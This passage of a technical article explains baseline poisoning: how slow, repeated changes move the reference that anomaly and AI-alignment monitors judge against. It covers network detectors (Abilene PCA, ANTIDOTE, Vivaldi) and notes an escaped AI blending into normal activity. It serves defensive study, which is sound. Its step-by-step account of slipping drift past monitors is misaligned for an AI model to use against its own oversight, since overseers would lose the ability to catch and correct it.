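# Manipulating the baseline that alignment monitors compare against

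## What a monitor's baseline is and how it can be moved

A monitor is a person or program that raises an alarm when a system's behaviour departs too far from a reference, or baseline. The baseline can be a record of how the system used to behave, a collection of human judgments about which answers are good, or a statement of what people value. Network operators use monitors to find intruders, plant engineers to find faults, and AI developers to check whether a deployed model still does what people want, which is roughly what the field means by alignment. Because the alarm depends on the baseline as well as the behaviour, someone can try to get bad behaviour past the monitor by changing the baseline. Baseline poisoning means feeding data into the baseline so that the monitor later accepts what it should have flagged.

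*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses one of the simplest monitors in practical use. The monitor turns each observation into a point x, computes the mean c of the points in its store, and raises an alarm when the distance ‖x − c‖ exceeds a threshold θ. Normal behaviour is then everything inside a ball of radius θ around c. Other monitors replace the mean with a trained model, or the distance with a different score, but the comparison has the same form. Increasing θ raises the false negative rate, the fraction of real attacks or faults that the monitor misses, and lowers the false positive rate α, the fraction of innocent observations that set off an alarm.

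### Three ways to silence an alarm

When an act falls outside the ball, an attacker can disguise it until it falls inside, tamper with the monitored system so that it behaves differently, or move c. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls these evasion, model poisoning and data poisoning. Evasion modifies the samples that a finished model receives, model poisoning takes control of a model and its parameters, and data poisoning controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Baseline poisoning is data poisoning that targets the monitor.

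Moving the baseline leaves different evidence from evading the monitor or tampering with the model. An evader must disguise every bad act, and an auditor can detect tampering by comparing the model with a trusted copy. Once the baseline has moved, bad behaviour needs no disguise and the model may be exactly the one its developer shipped, so the evidence is in the baseline's history.

An older classification, in *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), adds the attacker's purpose. It separates attacks on training ("causative") from attacks on operation ("exploratory"), which exploit a system's mistakes without changing what it learns. It also separates attacks that cause misses ("integrity") from those that cause false alarms ("availability"), and attacks on one chosen input from attacks on a broad class of inputs. Baseline poisoning in the sense used here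 is an attack on training that causes misses. The paper's example is a spam filter that retrains periodically on incoming mail. Before a campaign, the spammer sends harmless messages containing many of the words the campaign will use, and the filter learns to associate those words with legitimate mail. The plan fails if the filter does not retrain in time, or if the words are already too strongly associated with spam.

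An attacker with the same access to training data can also cause false alarms. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, reports that controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the spam filter SpamBayes unusable by causing it to block ordinary mail. A more focused attack kept victims from receiving a particular message 90% of the time. False alarms can also lead to misses, because an operator who gets too many may switch the monitor off, a danger that Kloft and Laskov mention.

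### Normal behaviour, preferences and public values

Most security monitors use a learned record of normal behaviour as their baseline. For an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, the record might include which tools it calls and how often. Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect an AI system that has escaped human control, converged on this kind of anomaly detection as the most practical method. One expert thought it was the best available approach to threats nobody has seen before, but warned that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend into normal activity.

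A record of normal behaviour is an indirect check on alignment. It tests whether the system still behaves as it did when somebody found it acceptable, so if nobody examined that early behaviour, closeness to it is weak evidence of alignment. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes monitors for long conversations with language models in which the decline began at the first turn, before the period that was supposed to define normal, so the baseline was bad from the start even though no attacker was involved.

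Human preference judgments address the question more directly. A preference label records which of two answers a rater judged to be better, and a reward model trained on many such labels scores new answers by how much people would approve of them. A monitor can raise an alarm when the score drops too low. The score reflects approval by the people who supplied the labels, or by whoever posed as them. Developers also use preference labels to train the AI models themselves, so tampering with the model and moving the reference are not always separate. The same bad labels can shift both, in which case the monitor will not raise an alarm.

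Stated public values, which institutions gather through surveys, consultations and invitations to comment, have the strongest claim to represent society at large. An official or a developer can compare a system's answers, or the rules it follows, with what the public has asked for. Often there is no numerical threshold, and a person judges whether the two are too far apart. Because this baseline consists entirely of submitted responses, how well it represents the public depends on who responded and whether each respondent was a separate, real person.

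### Why outsiders can add to a baseline

A baseline that never changed would be easy to protect, but operators of security monitors rarely keep one. Kloft and Laskov explain that network traffic varies with the time of day and the pattern of calls a computer makes depends on which programs it is running, so a record of normal behaviour goes out of date. For AI systems, *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists model updates, fine-tuning and prompt changes among the causes of drift, and notes that a model's behaviour may shift while its public name stays the same. Raters also have to judge answers on subjects that did not exist last year, and public opinion changes.

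Designers have built updating into baselines for decades. *The NIDES Statistical Component* (Javitz and Valdes, 1994) describes an intrusion detector developed by SRI International. NIDES kept a statistical profile of each user and updated it daily, halving the weight of old data every 30 days. Its designers wanted profiles to follow users as their habits changed, and they listed updating without human intervention among the criteria for judging any such detector.

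An outside attacker usually has no "write" permission, as Kloft and Laskov put it, and cannot edit the stored data, but does have "append" permission, because sending traffic to a server adds to the record of traffic. The usual protections for records do little about this. Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference*, a guide for people who run anomaly detectors, recommends cryptographic checks on log files and append-only logs. Both make it harder to alter past entries, but neither stops a poisoned observation that arrives through the normal channel, because the event it records really happened.

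AI applications also let users add data. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes an adversary who gradually works biased phrasing into conversations with a public-facing agent, and another who poisons the feedback a system keeps learning from. Anyone who can click an approval button, vote in a public ranking, join a survey panel or file a comment can add to a baseline of preferences or values.

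One honest person has little effect on such a baseline, so attacks usually involve many participants, real or fake. In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many participants to gain weight in a system that counts participants. Astroturfing is an organised campaign disguised as the spontaneous opinion of many people. The two often occur together but call for different defences. A reliable check that each account belongs to a separate person stops a Sybil attack, but not an astroturfing campaign that recruits thousands of real people and hides who organised them.

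### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much an updated baseline can let through. Let x be the behaviour under watch, in standard deviations from its starting point, and let b be the baseline, which also starts at zero. Each week the monitor compares x with b, raises an alarm if the gap exceeds 3, and then moves the baseline a fraction λ of the way towards what it has just observed:

b′ = b + λ(x − b)

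Now suppose the behaviour moves by a constant δ each week. If the gap this week is g, the update removes λg and the next week's movement adds δ, so the new gap is (1 − λ)g + δ. The two changes cancel when g = δ/λ. If the gap starts at zero, after t weeks it is (δ/λ)(1 − (1 − λ)ᵗ), which rises towards δ/λ but never exceeds it.

With λ = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 2. The alarm at 3 never sounds.

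| Week | Behaviour x (also its gap from a fixed reference at zero) | Moving baseline b | Gap x − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 52 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

After a year the behaviour has moved 5.2 standard deviations, well past anything the monitor would have accepted on the first day. A fixed reference at zero would have raised the alarm after about 30 weeks. The moving baseline limits only the speed of drift, so any drift of up to λ × 3 = 0.15 standard deviations a week passes, however far it eventually goes. A smaller λ lowers this limit, but detection is still slow. At λ = 0.025, the same drift sets off the alarm in week 55. The 30-day half-life of NIDES corresponds to a larger λ of about 0.15 a week, at which this drift would leave a gap of only 0.7 standard deviations.

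The example makes the attack look easier than it is in two ways. First, it ignores the noise in real measurements. If each weekly figure had a random scatter of one standard deviation, a gap of 2 would set off the alarm about one week in six, which an attentive operator ought to notice. The attacker can avoid this by drifting more slowly. At δ = 0.02 the gap settles at 0.4 and alarms stay rare, but covering the same 5.2 standard deviations takes five years. Second, the example assumes that all the data entering the baseline come from the drifting behaviour. If an attacker controls only a limited share ν of the data, the rest keep pulling the baseline back, and under some conditions there is a provable limit on how far it can move.

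Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, simulated a similar case, in which an AI agent choosing among six tools gradually shifted from safe ones to borderline ones without ever breaking a hard rule. One detector compared the agent with its own rolling history. Its score reached 0.388 at step 261, then fell to 0.270 by step 299 as the new behaviour filled the history. A second score, measured against a reference frozen at the start, crossed its alarm level of 0.20 at step 256 and was at 0.217 when the run ended. The relevant result is the fall in the rolling score, because the two scores are on different scales and can't be compared by height to judge which detector is better. Fernandez expects the rolling score to sink almost to zero over a long period of operation, but this was a single run with no attacker, and it ended well before that point.

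### What a fixed reference costs

The obvious answer is to freeze the baseline. But the calculation above contains no fact about motive. If the drift of 0.1 a week came from customers asking new kinds of question, the fixed reference would raise the same alarm in the same week, and would go on raising it until somebody replaced the reference. Or take a harmless software update that shifts behaviour by 4 standard deviations at once. A moving baseline with λ = 0.05, if it also learns from observations it has flagged, gives six weekly alarms and then accepts the new level. The fixed reference never accepts it. (The six weeks are a weakness as well. If the jump was malicious and nobody acted on the alarms, they stop on their own.)

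Detectors that use a fixed baseline also miss some drift. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, corrupted the sensor readings of four simulated robots and compared the errors in predicting each robot's next state with errors from an undisturbed opening period. Below a certain rate of drift, the detectors almost never raised an alarm, perhaps partly because each run ended after 1,000 steps, before slow drift had gone far. But drift that swung back and forth escaped every detector even when it was large. For one robot, detectors raised alarms in 12% to 44% of runs with practically no drift.

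One compromise is to let the working baseline move but keep a protected reference set that live data never update. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies this to companies that use one language model to judge the output of another. The judge is the reference, and its supplier may change it without notice. Li's monitor regularly gives the judge the same set of old items, which humans scored before monitoring began. Changes in the monitored product cannot affect those items, so if the judge's scores on them shift, the judge has changed. In tests with a real change of judge version, the method attributed the shift to the judge in all 60 runs. The method cannot detect whether the human scores have gone out of date.

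Abstractions Lab's guide also advises having an analyst approve large changes to the baseline, along with starting from a period known to be clean and freezing updates when drift looks abnormal. It gives a shift of more than 20% in a key feature as an example of what should prompt an alert. Such a rule depends heavily on which earlier version the new baseline is compared with. In the worked example, the baseline never moves by more than 0.1 standard deviations in a week, so an analyst who compares each version with the previous one will approve all 52 and miss a problem that comparison with the first version would show.

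### How far evidence from networks carries over

Most of the measured evidence on moving a baseline comes from network security and preference learning. Security has the longer record. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to work on computer worms in 2006 and on spam in 2008. Some of this evidence should carry over to AI systems fairly directly. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes detectors that score the recorded actions of AI agents, and compares the task to intrusion detection over logs. Detectors that do well on familiar data usually also do well on new data, but the same study reports a case where this pattern reversed. If results can fail to transfer between two collections of agent records, applying a result about web traffic to an agent needs justification. The record in security is also not very encouraging,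 since experts quoted in *Signals in the Noise* say that hand-written signatures of known threats have historically worked better there than automatic anomaly flags.

The argument has to be made case by case because the quantities that decide the outcome differ so much. On a busy network, an attacker's traffic mixes with that of thousands of honest users, so it is reasonable to assume that ν, the attacker's share of the data, is small. When a monitor compares an AI agent with its own past, the agent supplies the whole record, so ν is 1 and a guarantee that assumes a small ν gives no protection. A public consultation collects its data once and then closes, so the attacker has no λ to exploit and no need for patience, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the attacker's share of the submissions.

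## Two network systems misled by small, repeated changes

Abilene was the backbone network of Internet2, a consortium of American universities, and researchers often tested anomaly detectors on its traffic records. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) uses these records to measure how far an attacker could change what such a detector accepts as normal. The network had 12 sites joined by 15 two-way links. Counting each direction separately, and adding one link into and one out of every site, gives 54 "virtual links". The records give the average traffic volume on each virtual link for every five-minute interval, or 2,016 measurements per link each week.

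The detector looks for denial-of-service attacks, floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a victim. A flow is the traffic that enters at one site and leaves at another. With 12 sites there are 144 possible flows, including those that enter and leave at the same site. A flood would stand out in the volume of its own flow, but operators can readily observe only the links, where many flows add together.

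### How the detector learns what is normal

Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed the detector in 2004. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. Nelson (2010) describes the procedure in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*.

Each five-minute record is a list of 54 volumes, which the detector treats as a point x in a space of 54 dimensions. The detector computes the mean c of a week of points and subtracts c from each one. It then finds the direction along which the centred points have the greatest variance, then the perpendicular direction with the greatest remaining variance, and so on. It stops after four directions on Abilene, because a few large flows dominate the links and four directions capture most of the variation. These four directions span the "normal subspace".

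Suppose, for example, that two links usually carry the same volume. A record of 100 on each link (a quiet period) and a record of 200 on each (a busy one) both lie on the line of equal volumes, so both are normal. A record of 100 on one link and 200 on the other lies off the line, so it is abnormal, although neither volume is unusual by itself.

For a new record, the detector splits x − c into a part inside the normal subspace and a remainder perpendicular to it, the residual r. It raises an alarm when ‖r‖² exceeds a threshold. The threshold formula uses the spread of residuals in the training week and assumes they are normally distributed. Because traffic drifts, the detector retrains every week on the past week's records, leaving out those it flagged. It learns a new mean, new directions and a new threshold, so the baseline includes a set of directions as well as a centre.

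### Why uneven extra traffic hides a later flood

A flood adds volume to every link on its route, so it pushes the record in a fixed direction. If φ is the angle between that direction and the normal subspace, a flood of size d adds a residual of length d sin φ. This length is d at 90 degrees and d/2 at 30 degrees. Because the detector squares the residual, the flood contributes only a quarter as much to the score at 30 degrees as at 90. If the attacker can tilt the subspace towards the route, a flood of the same size can go unnoticed.

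PCA picks its directions by variance alone, so extra traffic shifts them only if it is uneven. Traffic added at a constant rate only raises the mean, which the detector subtracts. For example, adding 10 units in every interval adds no variance, while adding 100 units in one interval out of ten uses the same total volume and adds a variance of 900. As the variance along the route grows, a direction closer to the route captures more of the total variance, and the subspace rotates toward the route.

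The attacker in the main experiments controls a single site and adds traffic along the flow that will later carry the flood. In the previous section's terms, this attacker has only permission to append, because it cannot delay or remove anyone else's traffic or falsify the volume reports that routers send.

On clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. When Rubinstein and colleagues added traffic throughout the training week, an average increase of 4% on the links along the route doubled the miss rate, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%. The attacker in these tests could see how busy the site's own link was and added more traffic when it was already busy. Adding traffic at random worked less well. Giving the detector more principal components did not protect it.

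*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), a fuller paper published the next year, reported a 28% miss rate for the same 10% increase. It also tested an attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and could add traffic to any link. With that attacker, the miss rate was 38% for a 10% increase and about 90% for a 30% increase. Nobody could know this much in practice. Rubinstein and colleagues included the case to find the limits of the method.

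These percentages are averages over simulated floods, one on each of the 144 flows in each of the 2,016 intervals of the test week. The researchers chose two weeks in August 2004 when the detector did especially well, which if anything favours the detector. But they made every flood the same size, whatever the usual volume of its flow, so the percentages are better for comparing conditions than for predicting how often a real flood would go undetected. The 2009 paper notes that an attacker who fails can try again, although each failure would set off an alarm.

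An operator who suspected poisoning could not fix the problem by lowering the threshold. With 20% extra traffic, the detector separated floods from ordinary records little better than chance at any threshold.

### Spreading the poison over several weeks

If extra traffic appears suddenly, the detector may flag it as anomalous and discard it before retraining. An attacker can instead start with a small amount and increase it every week, so that each addition looks acceptable to a detector trained on the previous week's traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" attack, after the folk tale about a frog that does not notice its water slowly heating. In their 2008 results, traffic growth of 5% a week over three weeks gave a 50% chance of evasion.

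The 2009 paper compares several weekly growth rates for the added traffic. At 15%, the miss rate passed 70% within three weeks, but the detector at first rejected a fairly large part of the added traffic. After about a month it had accepted enough to distort its model, and the rejection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the slower schedules had throughout.

The attacker had to raise traffic by about 18% to reach a 50% miss rate within a single training week. In the slow attack, three weekly rises of 5% compound to about 16%, which is nearly as much, so the clearer advantage is that no week differs much from the last. Rubinstein and colleagues instead stress how much less traffic the slow attack needs.

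The evidence for the slow attack is weaker than for the one-week attack because it comes from synthetic data. The real Abilene traffic changed so much over six months that the PCA detector did not work consistently from one week to the next, even with no attacker. The researchers therefore fitted a model of daily and weekly cycles, random noise and occasional anomalies to one real week, and used it to generate further weeks with the same overall pattern. They argue that PCA ought to succeed on such easy data. Its failure is therefore stronger evidence of a weakness, but the test does not show how well the attack would work amid real drift, which could hide the added traffic or cancel its effect.

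Some of the weakness is specific to PCA rather than common to learned baselines. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues, in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, studied a week of traffic from Abilene and from another backbone, Geant, and found the method hard to tune in practice. As Nelson notes, they also showed that an ordinary routing outage can contaminate the normal subspace. Because an accident can mislead the detector, it is a fairly easy target for an attacker.

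### ANTIDOTE: a baseline that extreme records move less

The defence that gives the 2009 paper its name keeps the weekly retraining and the geometry of PCA but replaces the statistics that a minority of extreme records can distort.

Variance is sensitive to outliers because it squares every deviation. ANTIDOTE instead uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the values' distances from their median. For the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the standard deviation is about 1.6 and the MAD is 1. If the 12 becomes 100, the standard deviation rises to about 40 but the MAD is still 1.

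ANTIDOTE looks for the directions along which the traffic records have the largest MAD. No efficient method finds these exactly, so it uses the PCA-GRID algorithm, which tries a grid of candidate directions and searches more finely around the best one. It also centres the data on the spatial median instead of the mean. The spatial median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the records.

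Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the share of the data an attacker must control to move an estimate as far as they like. The MAD's breakdown point is 50%, the highest possible, though a smaller share can still move the estimate somewhat. Nelson illustrates this with 35% poisoning by the attacker who knows everything. The main direction found by PCA swings far towards the target flow, while PCA-GRID's rotates only slightly.

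The threshold had to change as well. The original formula assumes normally distributed residuals, but the real ones included more extreme values. Applied to residuals from PCA-GRID, it set the threshold much too low, so the defence would have missed fewer attacks but raised many more false alarms on ordinary traffic. ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values. It uses the median and the MAD for the fit so that poisoned records have little influence on the threshold either.

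In Nelson's comparison, 10% extra traffic badly degraded PCA's trade-off between detections and false alarms but only slightly affected ANTIDOTE's. ANTIDOTE's protection held for nearly all of the 144 flows. Nelson describes its loss on clean data, in both false negatives and false positives, as insignificant. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) likewise reports that ANTIDOTE keeps a much lower false positive rate than PCA under poisoning. Both detectors remained weak on one flow at the Washington site, where floods left fairly small residuals even with an unpoisoned baseline.

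This is a good result for an easy change, but the attacks all worked by raising variance, which PCA relies on and ANTIDOTE does not. The result doesn't establish how well ANTIDOTE would resist an attacker who designed the extra traffic around the MAD.

Another defence is to test how each new item affects the detector before accepting it. Nelson tried this on SpamBayes, the spam filter mentioned earlier, training it with and without each new message and rejecting any message that noticeably worsened its performance on mail with known labels. The screen caught every message in the broad attacks on ordinary mail. In the targeted attacks on a single email, it caught between 7% and 25% of the messages, depending on how much of that email the attacker could guess. It also lowered accuracy on legitimate mail from 98% to 95%. The Abilene attack is closer to the targeted kind because it weakens detection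 on one flow and does no visible harm until the flood arrives. Such a screen would probably miss much of it unless the operator tested every retrained detector on simulated floods along every flow.

### Vivaldi: coordinates built from other computers' reports

Abilene's detector had one operator and one model. In Vivaldi, a system for estimating network delay, every computer maintains its own model using reports from other computers, and some of those reports may be deliberately false.

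Peer-to-peer programs often have to find which computers are close, for example to choose where to download a file from. Measuring every pair takes a lot of work because 400 computers make 79,800 pairs. Vivaldi instead gives each computer coordinates, so that the distance between two computers' coordinates predicts the round-trip time of a message between them. The file-sharing program Vuze used a system of this kind.

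The designers modelled Vivaldi on a set of weights joined by springs. Computer i asks computer j for its coordinates and times the reply. If the reply takes r milliseconds, i updates its own coordinates by

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + η(r − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖)u

where u is a vector of length 1 pointing from j towards i, and η is a fraction that depends on how accurate each computer believes its own coordinates to be. If the coordinates are 40 milliseconds apart but the reply takes 50, i moves a fraction of the missing 10 milliseconds away from j. Like the moving average in the earlier worked example, the rule closes part of a gap at every step. But here the gap depends on what j reports about itself, so a computer that reports false coordinates can push or pull its neighbours.

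Early attacks on Vivaldi used wildly false coordinates, and designers responded with filters. Each computer monitored the reports it received, using those it had already accepted as its baseline. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2009) described a way round such filters, and Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues extended the work to more defences in a longer paper with the same main title. The attackers change the coordinates they report by a small amount each time, always in the same direction.

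The researchers ran the attack on PlanetLab, an international testbed of research computers, where about 400 machines were available on average. They let the coordinates settle for two hours before the attackers joined. Their main measure was relative error, the difference between estimated and actual delay divided by the actual delay. The median error was 0.11 without attackers. When 5% of the machines were attackers, it rose to 0.28 after 2 hours and 0.57 after 14.

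The two-hour figure is probably at the fast end. In other runs in the same paper, with 11% attackers, the error took about four hours to start rising when they moved their coordinates 2 milliseconds at a time, and two hours when they used steps of 5 or 10 milliseconds. After 16 hours, steps of 10 milliseconds had brought the error to 0.6, while steps of 50 or 100 had brought it only to 0.4. Steps of 250 milliseconds failed, so the filter did stop the largest false movements.

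An attacker who controls a small share of the computers can have a large effect because each computer works with only a few neighbours. Chan-Tin and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the computers are malicious, a list of 32 neighbours has a 96.5% chance of including at least one. A Sybil attack could raise the attacker's share further with little effort.

Attackers could also use the method to appear as a victim's nearest neighbour in the network. By reporting coordinates just beside the victim's, attackers making up 11% of the machines succeeded 41% of the time. In a file-sharing program, the victim would then look for files on their machines first.

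### Why outlier filters, trusted computers and witnesses failed

The first defence, by Zage and Nita-Rotaru, measures how unusual a report is by its Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the average, adjusted for how much each quantity normally varies. One filter compares a report's stated error, change in coordinates and delay with the last 64 updates, and another uses a longer history. Both reject reports that are too far from the average and add the rest to their records. A report containing a small lie is therefore accepted, and the filter treats it as normal behaviour when judging the next report.

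Chan-Tin and colleagues used looser thresholds than the designers had published, because they found that the original values did not suit PlanetLab. Seibert, Becker and colleagues later simulated the same filter in *Securing Virtual Coordinates by Enforcing Physical Laws*, and gradual lies defeated it even with strict thresholds.

A second scheme, by Kaafar and colleagues, relies on a minority of trusted computers that communicate only with each other, so attackers cannot influence them. The trusted computers use their own measurements to work out settings for a Kalman filter, which predicts the next value of a noisy quantity. Ordinary computers use those settings to predict how large an error the next report should show, and they reject the report if its error differs too much from the prediction.

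Chan-Tin and colleagues designated 8% of the machines as trusted and had the attackers pull two groups of computers in opposite directions. The filter flagged very few of the false reports. When 20% of the machines were attackers, computers ended up on average 2.2 times as far from the centre of the other group as from the centre of their own. The trusted machines had supplied an estimate, free of the attackers' influence, of how large an error to expect. But ordinary computers still took their positions from untrusted neighbours, and a series of false reports can stay within that estimate at every step.

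The extent of the harm is less clear than in the first experiment. The median relative error stayed the same even with 20% attackers, and the damage showed up only in the separation between the groups. The researchers interpret the steady error as a sign that the attack was hard to notice. It also means that typical delay estimates were no less accurate by the measure they used elsewhere.

The third scheme, Veracity, uses seven other computers as witnesses when a computer reports new coordinates. Each witness measures its own delay to that computer and compares it with the delay the new coordinates imply. The recipient accepts the report if at least four witnesses find an error below 40%. In a second check, the recipient asks seven random computers whether accepting the report would make its own coordinates noticeably less accurate.

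A majority vote protects against a few dishonest witnesses, but not against a lie small enough that all the honest witnesses tolerate it. In tests on more than 450 PlanetLab machines, the attackers moved their reported coordinates 15 milliseconds at a time and never failed either check. When attackers made up 15% of the network, computers ended up about three times as far from the other group's centre as from their own group's. The witnesses' coordinates also came from the network under attack, so as the lies spread, the witnesses were probably comparing false positions with positions that had already shifted.

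Chan-Tin and colleagues conclude that rejecting bad inputs by statistics or reputation cannot secure a coordinate system. Their results support this well for filters that learn from recent reports, but do not rule out a check that uses something the reports cannot change. Two later defences used such a check.

### Training on known attacks

Becker, Seibert and colleagues, in *Securing Application-Level Topology Estimation Networks*, trained classifiers on examples labelled as normal or as attack. Such a classifier checks whether a pattern in seven measured features looks more like the normal examples or the attacks, rather than whether a report resembles recent ones. Live reports do not alter the examples.

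The researchers tested decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and support vector machines, which find a boundary between the two classes. The attacks included gradual lies, attempts to split the network and older attacks with large or random coordinates. The researchers also mixed the attacks in sequences with quiet periods between them, so that a detector could not rely on one steady pattern. The classifiers identified about 95% of the attacks in simulations and on PlanetLab, and decision trees produced far fewer false alarms.

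This counters the claim that gradual lies leave no usable trace. However, the classifier can only learn attacks that somebody has already identified and labelled, so an attacker who invents a new pattern starts with the advantage. If operators kept the classifier up to date with newly labelled live data, they would again give poisoned data a way into the baseline.

### Invariants that honest reports must satisfy

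Seibert and colleagues based their system, Newton, on the laws of motion rather than on normal behaviour learned from past reports. Vivaldi imitates weights and springs, so honest computers should move roughly as weights on springs would. The researchers used the laws of motion to derive three invariants, which are properties that hold as long as a system follows its rules.

The first invariant is that the average position of the computers should stay at the origin. They all start there, and in a system of springs every push has an equal and opposite push, so the centre of mass does not move. Each computer averages its own coordinates with those of its randomly chosen neighbours. If the average drifts more than 20 milliseconds from the origin, the computer finds the neighbour whose pushes contributed most to the drift and ignores that neighbour's push.

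The second invariant is that a third computer should push two nearby computers in much the same way, so each can predict how the other ought to move. Newton discards a report that differs from the prediction by more than 35 milliseconds. In tests, this caught 84% of malicious reports and discarded 11% of honest ones. A limit of 10 milliseconds would have caught 98% of malicious reports but also discarded 57% of honest ones.

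The third invariant is that pushes should weaken as the springs settle. Real networks never settle completely, because routes change and delays do not fit perfectly into any geometry. Newton therefore uses a looser test and ignores any push much larger than the median push from comparable neighbours. It sets the threshold using the median absolute deviation, which ANTIDOTE also uses.

In a simulation of 1,740 computers, 10% of which lied gradually, the average position moved to about (100, 100) under the older outlier filter. Under Newton, it reached about (13, 15), almost exactly 20 milliseconds from the origin, before the computers began to identify and ignore the liars. Newton's first invariant limits how far the average can move in total, while the outlier filter limited only how fast it moved. Researchers also proved limits on displacement for the web-traffic detector in the next section.

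No single invariant was enough. Two groups of attackers who pull in opposite directions leave the average at the origin, so the first check misses them and Newton needs the other two. Attackers can also influence the third check, because it takes its median from the current neighbours. Newton kept its accuracy with 50% attackers but began to lose it at 60% and 70%. Seibert and colleagues estimate that at 70%, attackers make up about 54% of a typical computer's neighbours, a majority that can control the median.

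In a PlanetLab test without attackers, Newton's typical error was 9 milliseconds, compared with 12 for ordinary Vivaldi, and its coordinates were steadier. The researchers attribute this to Newton's lower sensitivity to honest messages that arrive late. A filter that discards some honest data can still improve a baseline if the discarded data were mostly noise.

The approach depends on the attacker having to report false data. False coordinates describe movements that no set of springs would produce, so a consistency check can detect them. The extra traffic on Abilene, however, was real. The routers counted it correctly and the volumes agreed at every point along the route. A check for internal contradictions would have passed every record, so the defence there had to limit the influence of extreme records instead.

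Seibert and colleagues also tested attackers who knew Newton's rules. When 30% of the computers falsified their reports as far as one of the thresholds allowed, prediction error did not rise significantly. In a new attack, the malicious computers slowly circled the origin together. This kept the average position fixed, and each movement was small enough to pass the other checks. Newton's coordinates became less steady than usual, but no less steady than those of ordinary Vivaldi without an attack, and accuracy fell only slightly.

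## A web-traffic detector and the limits on how far it can be pushed

Newton can limit how far false coordinates move because the coordinates of honest computers follow laws of motion. Kloft and Laskov proved a limit on how far an attacker can shift one of the simplest detectors that learns from web requests, which have no such laws to rely on. Their limit depends on how much of the data the attacker supplies, and it rests on assumptions that fail in some settings where people might want to apply it.

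### How the detector judges a request

The detector guards a web server against exploits, which are inputs that make a vulnerable program run an attacker's code. It counts how often each three-byte sequence occurs in a request. This represents the request as a point in a space with 256³ (about 16.8 million) dimensions, one for each possible sequence. The detector then rescales all points to the same distance from the origin, because requests vary so greatly in length that it would otherwise be inaccurate.

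Normal requests occupy the ball described earlier, which has radius r and a centre c at the mean of n training points. The detector learns only from requests inside the ball, adding each one to the training data and moving the centre slightly towards it. The operator sets a fixed r by hand, because an attacker could also poison a radius that updated itself.

Suppose an attacker wants the detector to accept an exploit A that lies outside the ball. Kloft and Laskov measure progress by the displacement D, the distance the centre has moved towards A, in radii:

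D = (c − c₀)·a / r

Here c₀ is the original centre and a is a vector of length 1 pointing from c₀ towards A. If A lies 1.18 radii from c₀, it is 0.18 radii outside the ball, and the detector will accept it once D reaches 0.18.

The analysis assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current position of the centre. This is fairly realistic, because anyone who can watch the traffic to the server sees roughly the data that the detector learns from and can compute the centre too.

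### When the attacker supplies all the new data

The detector discards any poisoned point that lands outside the ball, so the most effective point lies on the ball's edge in the direction of A. The centre then moves a little towards that point and the ball moves with it, so the next point can lie a little further out.

The size of each step depends on how many other points share in the mean. If the detector keeps all its data, it holds n + i points after i attack points, and the steps shrink as the store grows. Their sum is

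D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

In 2006, Nelson and Joseph first analysed the case where the detector never discards old data. They found that the attacker needs at least n(eᴰ − 1) points, which grows exponentially with the distance. This is encouraging for the defender, but such a detector also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate change, which defeats the purpose of updating it.

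Kloft and Laskov therefore studied a fixed window of n points. In the version that is easiest to analyse, each new point replaces a copy of the current mean, so every attack point moves the centre by 1/n of a radius:

D = i/n

With n = 1,000, the two formulas give these numbers of attack points:

| Displacement D | All data kept (at least) | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
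| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |

The fixed window is much weaker than keeping all the data over long distances, but almost as strong over short ones. The real exploits in the test below all lay less than 0.18 radii outside the ball, so keeping all the data would have made little difference for them.

Changing which point is dropped does not make the fixed window secure. Dropping a random point gives the same result on average, and Kloft and Laskov argue that dropping the oldest is no safer. In simulations with 100 training points, the centre still moved at a steady rate when the stored point nearest to the new one was dropped, even though this rule should keep the training data varied. The rate rose with the number of dimensions, until this rule was less secure than replacing the mean.

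In a test of the nearest-point rule on real web traffic, the attacker had to replace between 2% and 35% of the 250 training requests, or roughly 5 to 90, depending on the exploit. The attack progressed about half as fast as D = i/n predicts, probably because an attacker has to send actual requests and can only approximate the ideal point.

### When the attacker supplies only a share

A working server also receives honest requests, and these pull the centre back. Let ν be the probability that the next point comes from the attacker. An attack point moves the centre forward by 1/n. An honest point lies on average at the old centre, D radii behind the current one, so it moves the centre back by D/n. The expected displacement after the next point is

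D′ = D + ν/n − (1 − ν)D/n

The forward and backward movements cancel when ν = (1 − ν)D. Starting from zero, the expected displacement rises towards this level and never passes it:

E(D) ≤ ν/(1 − ν)

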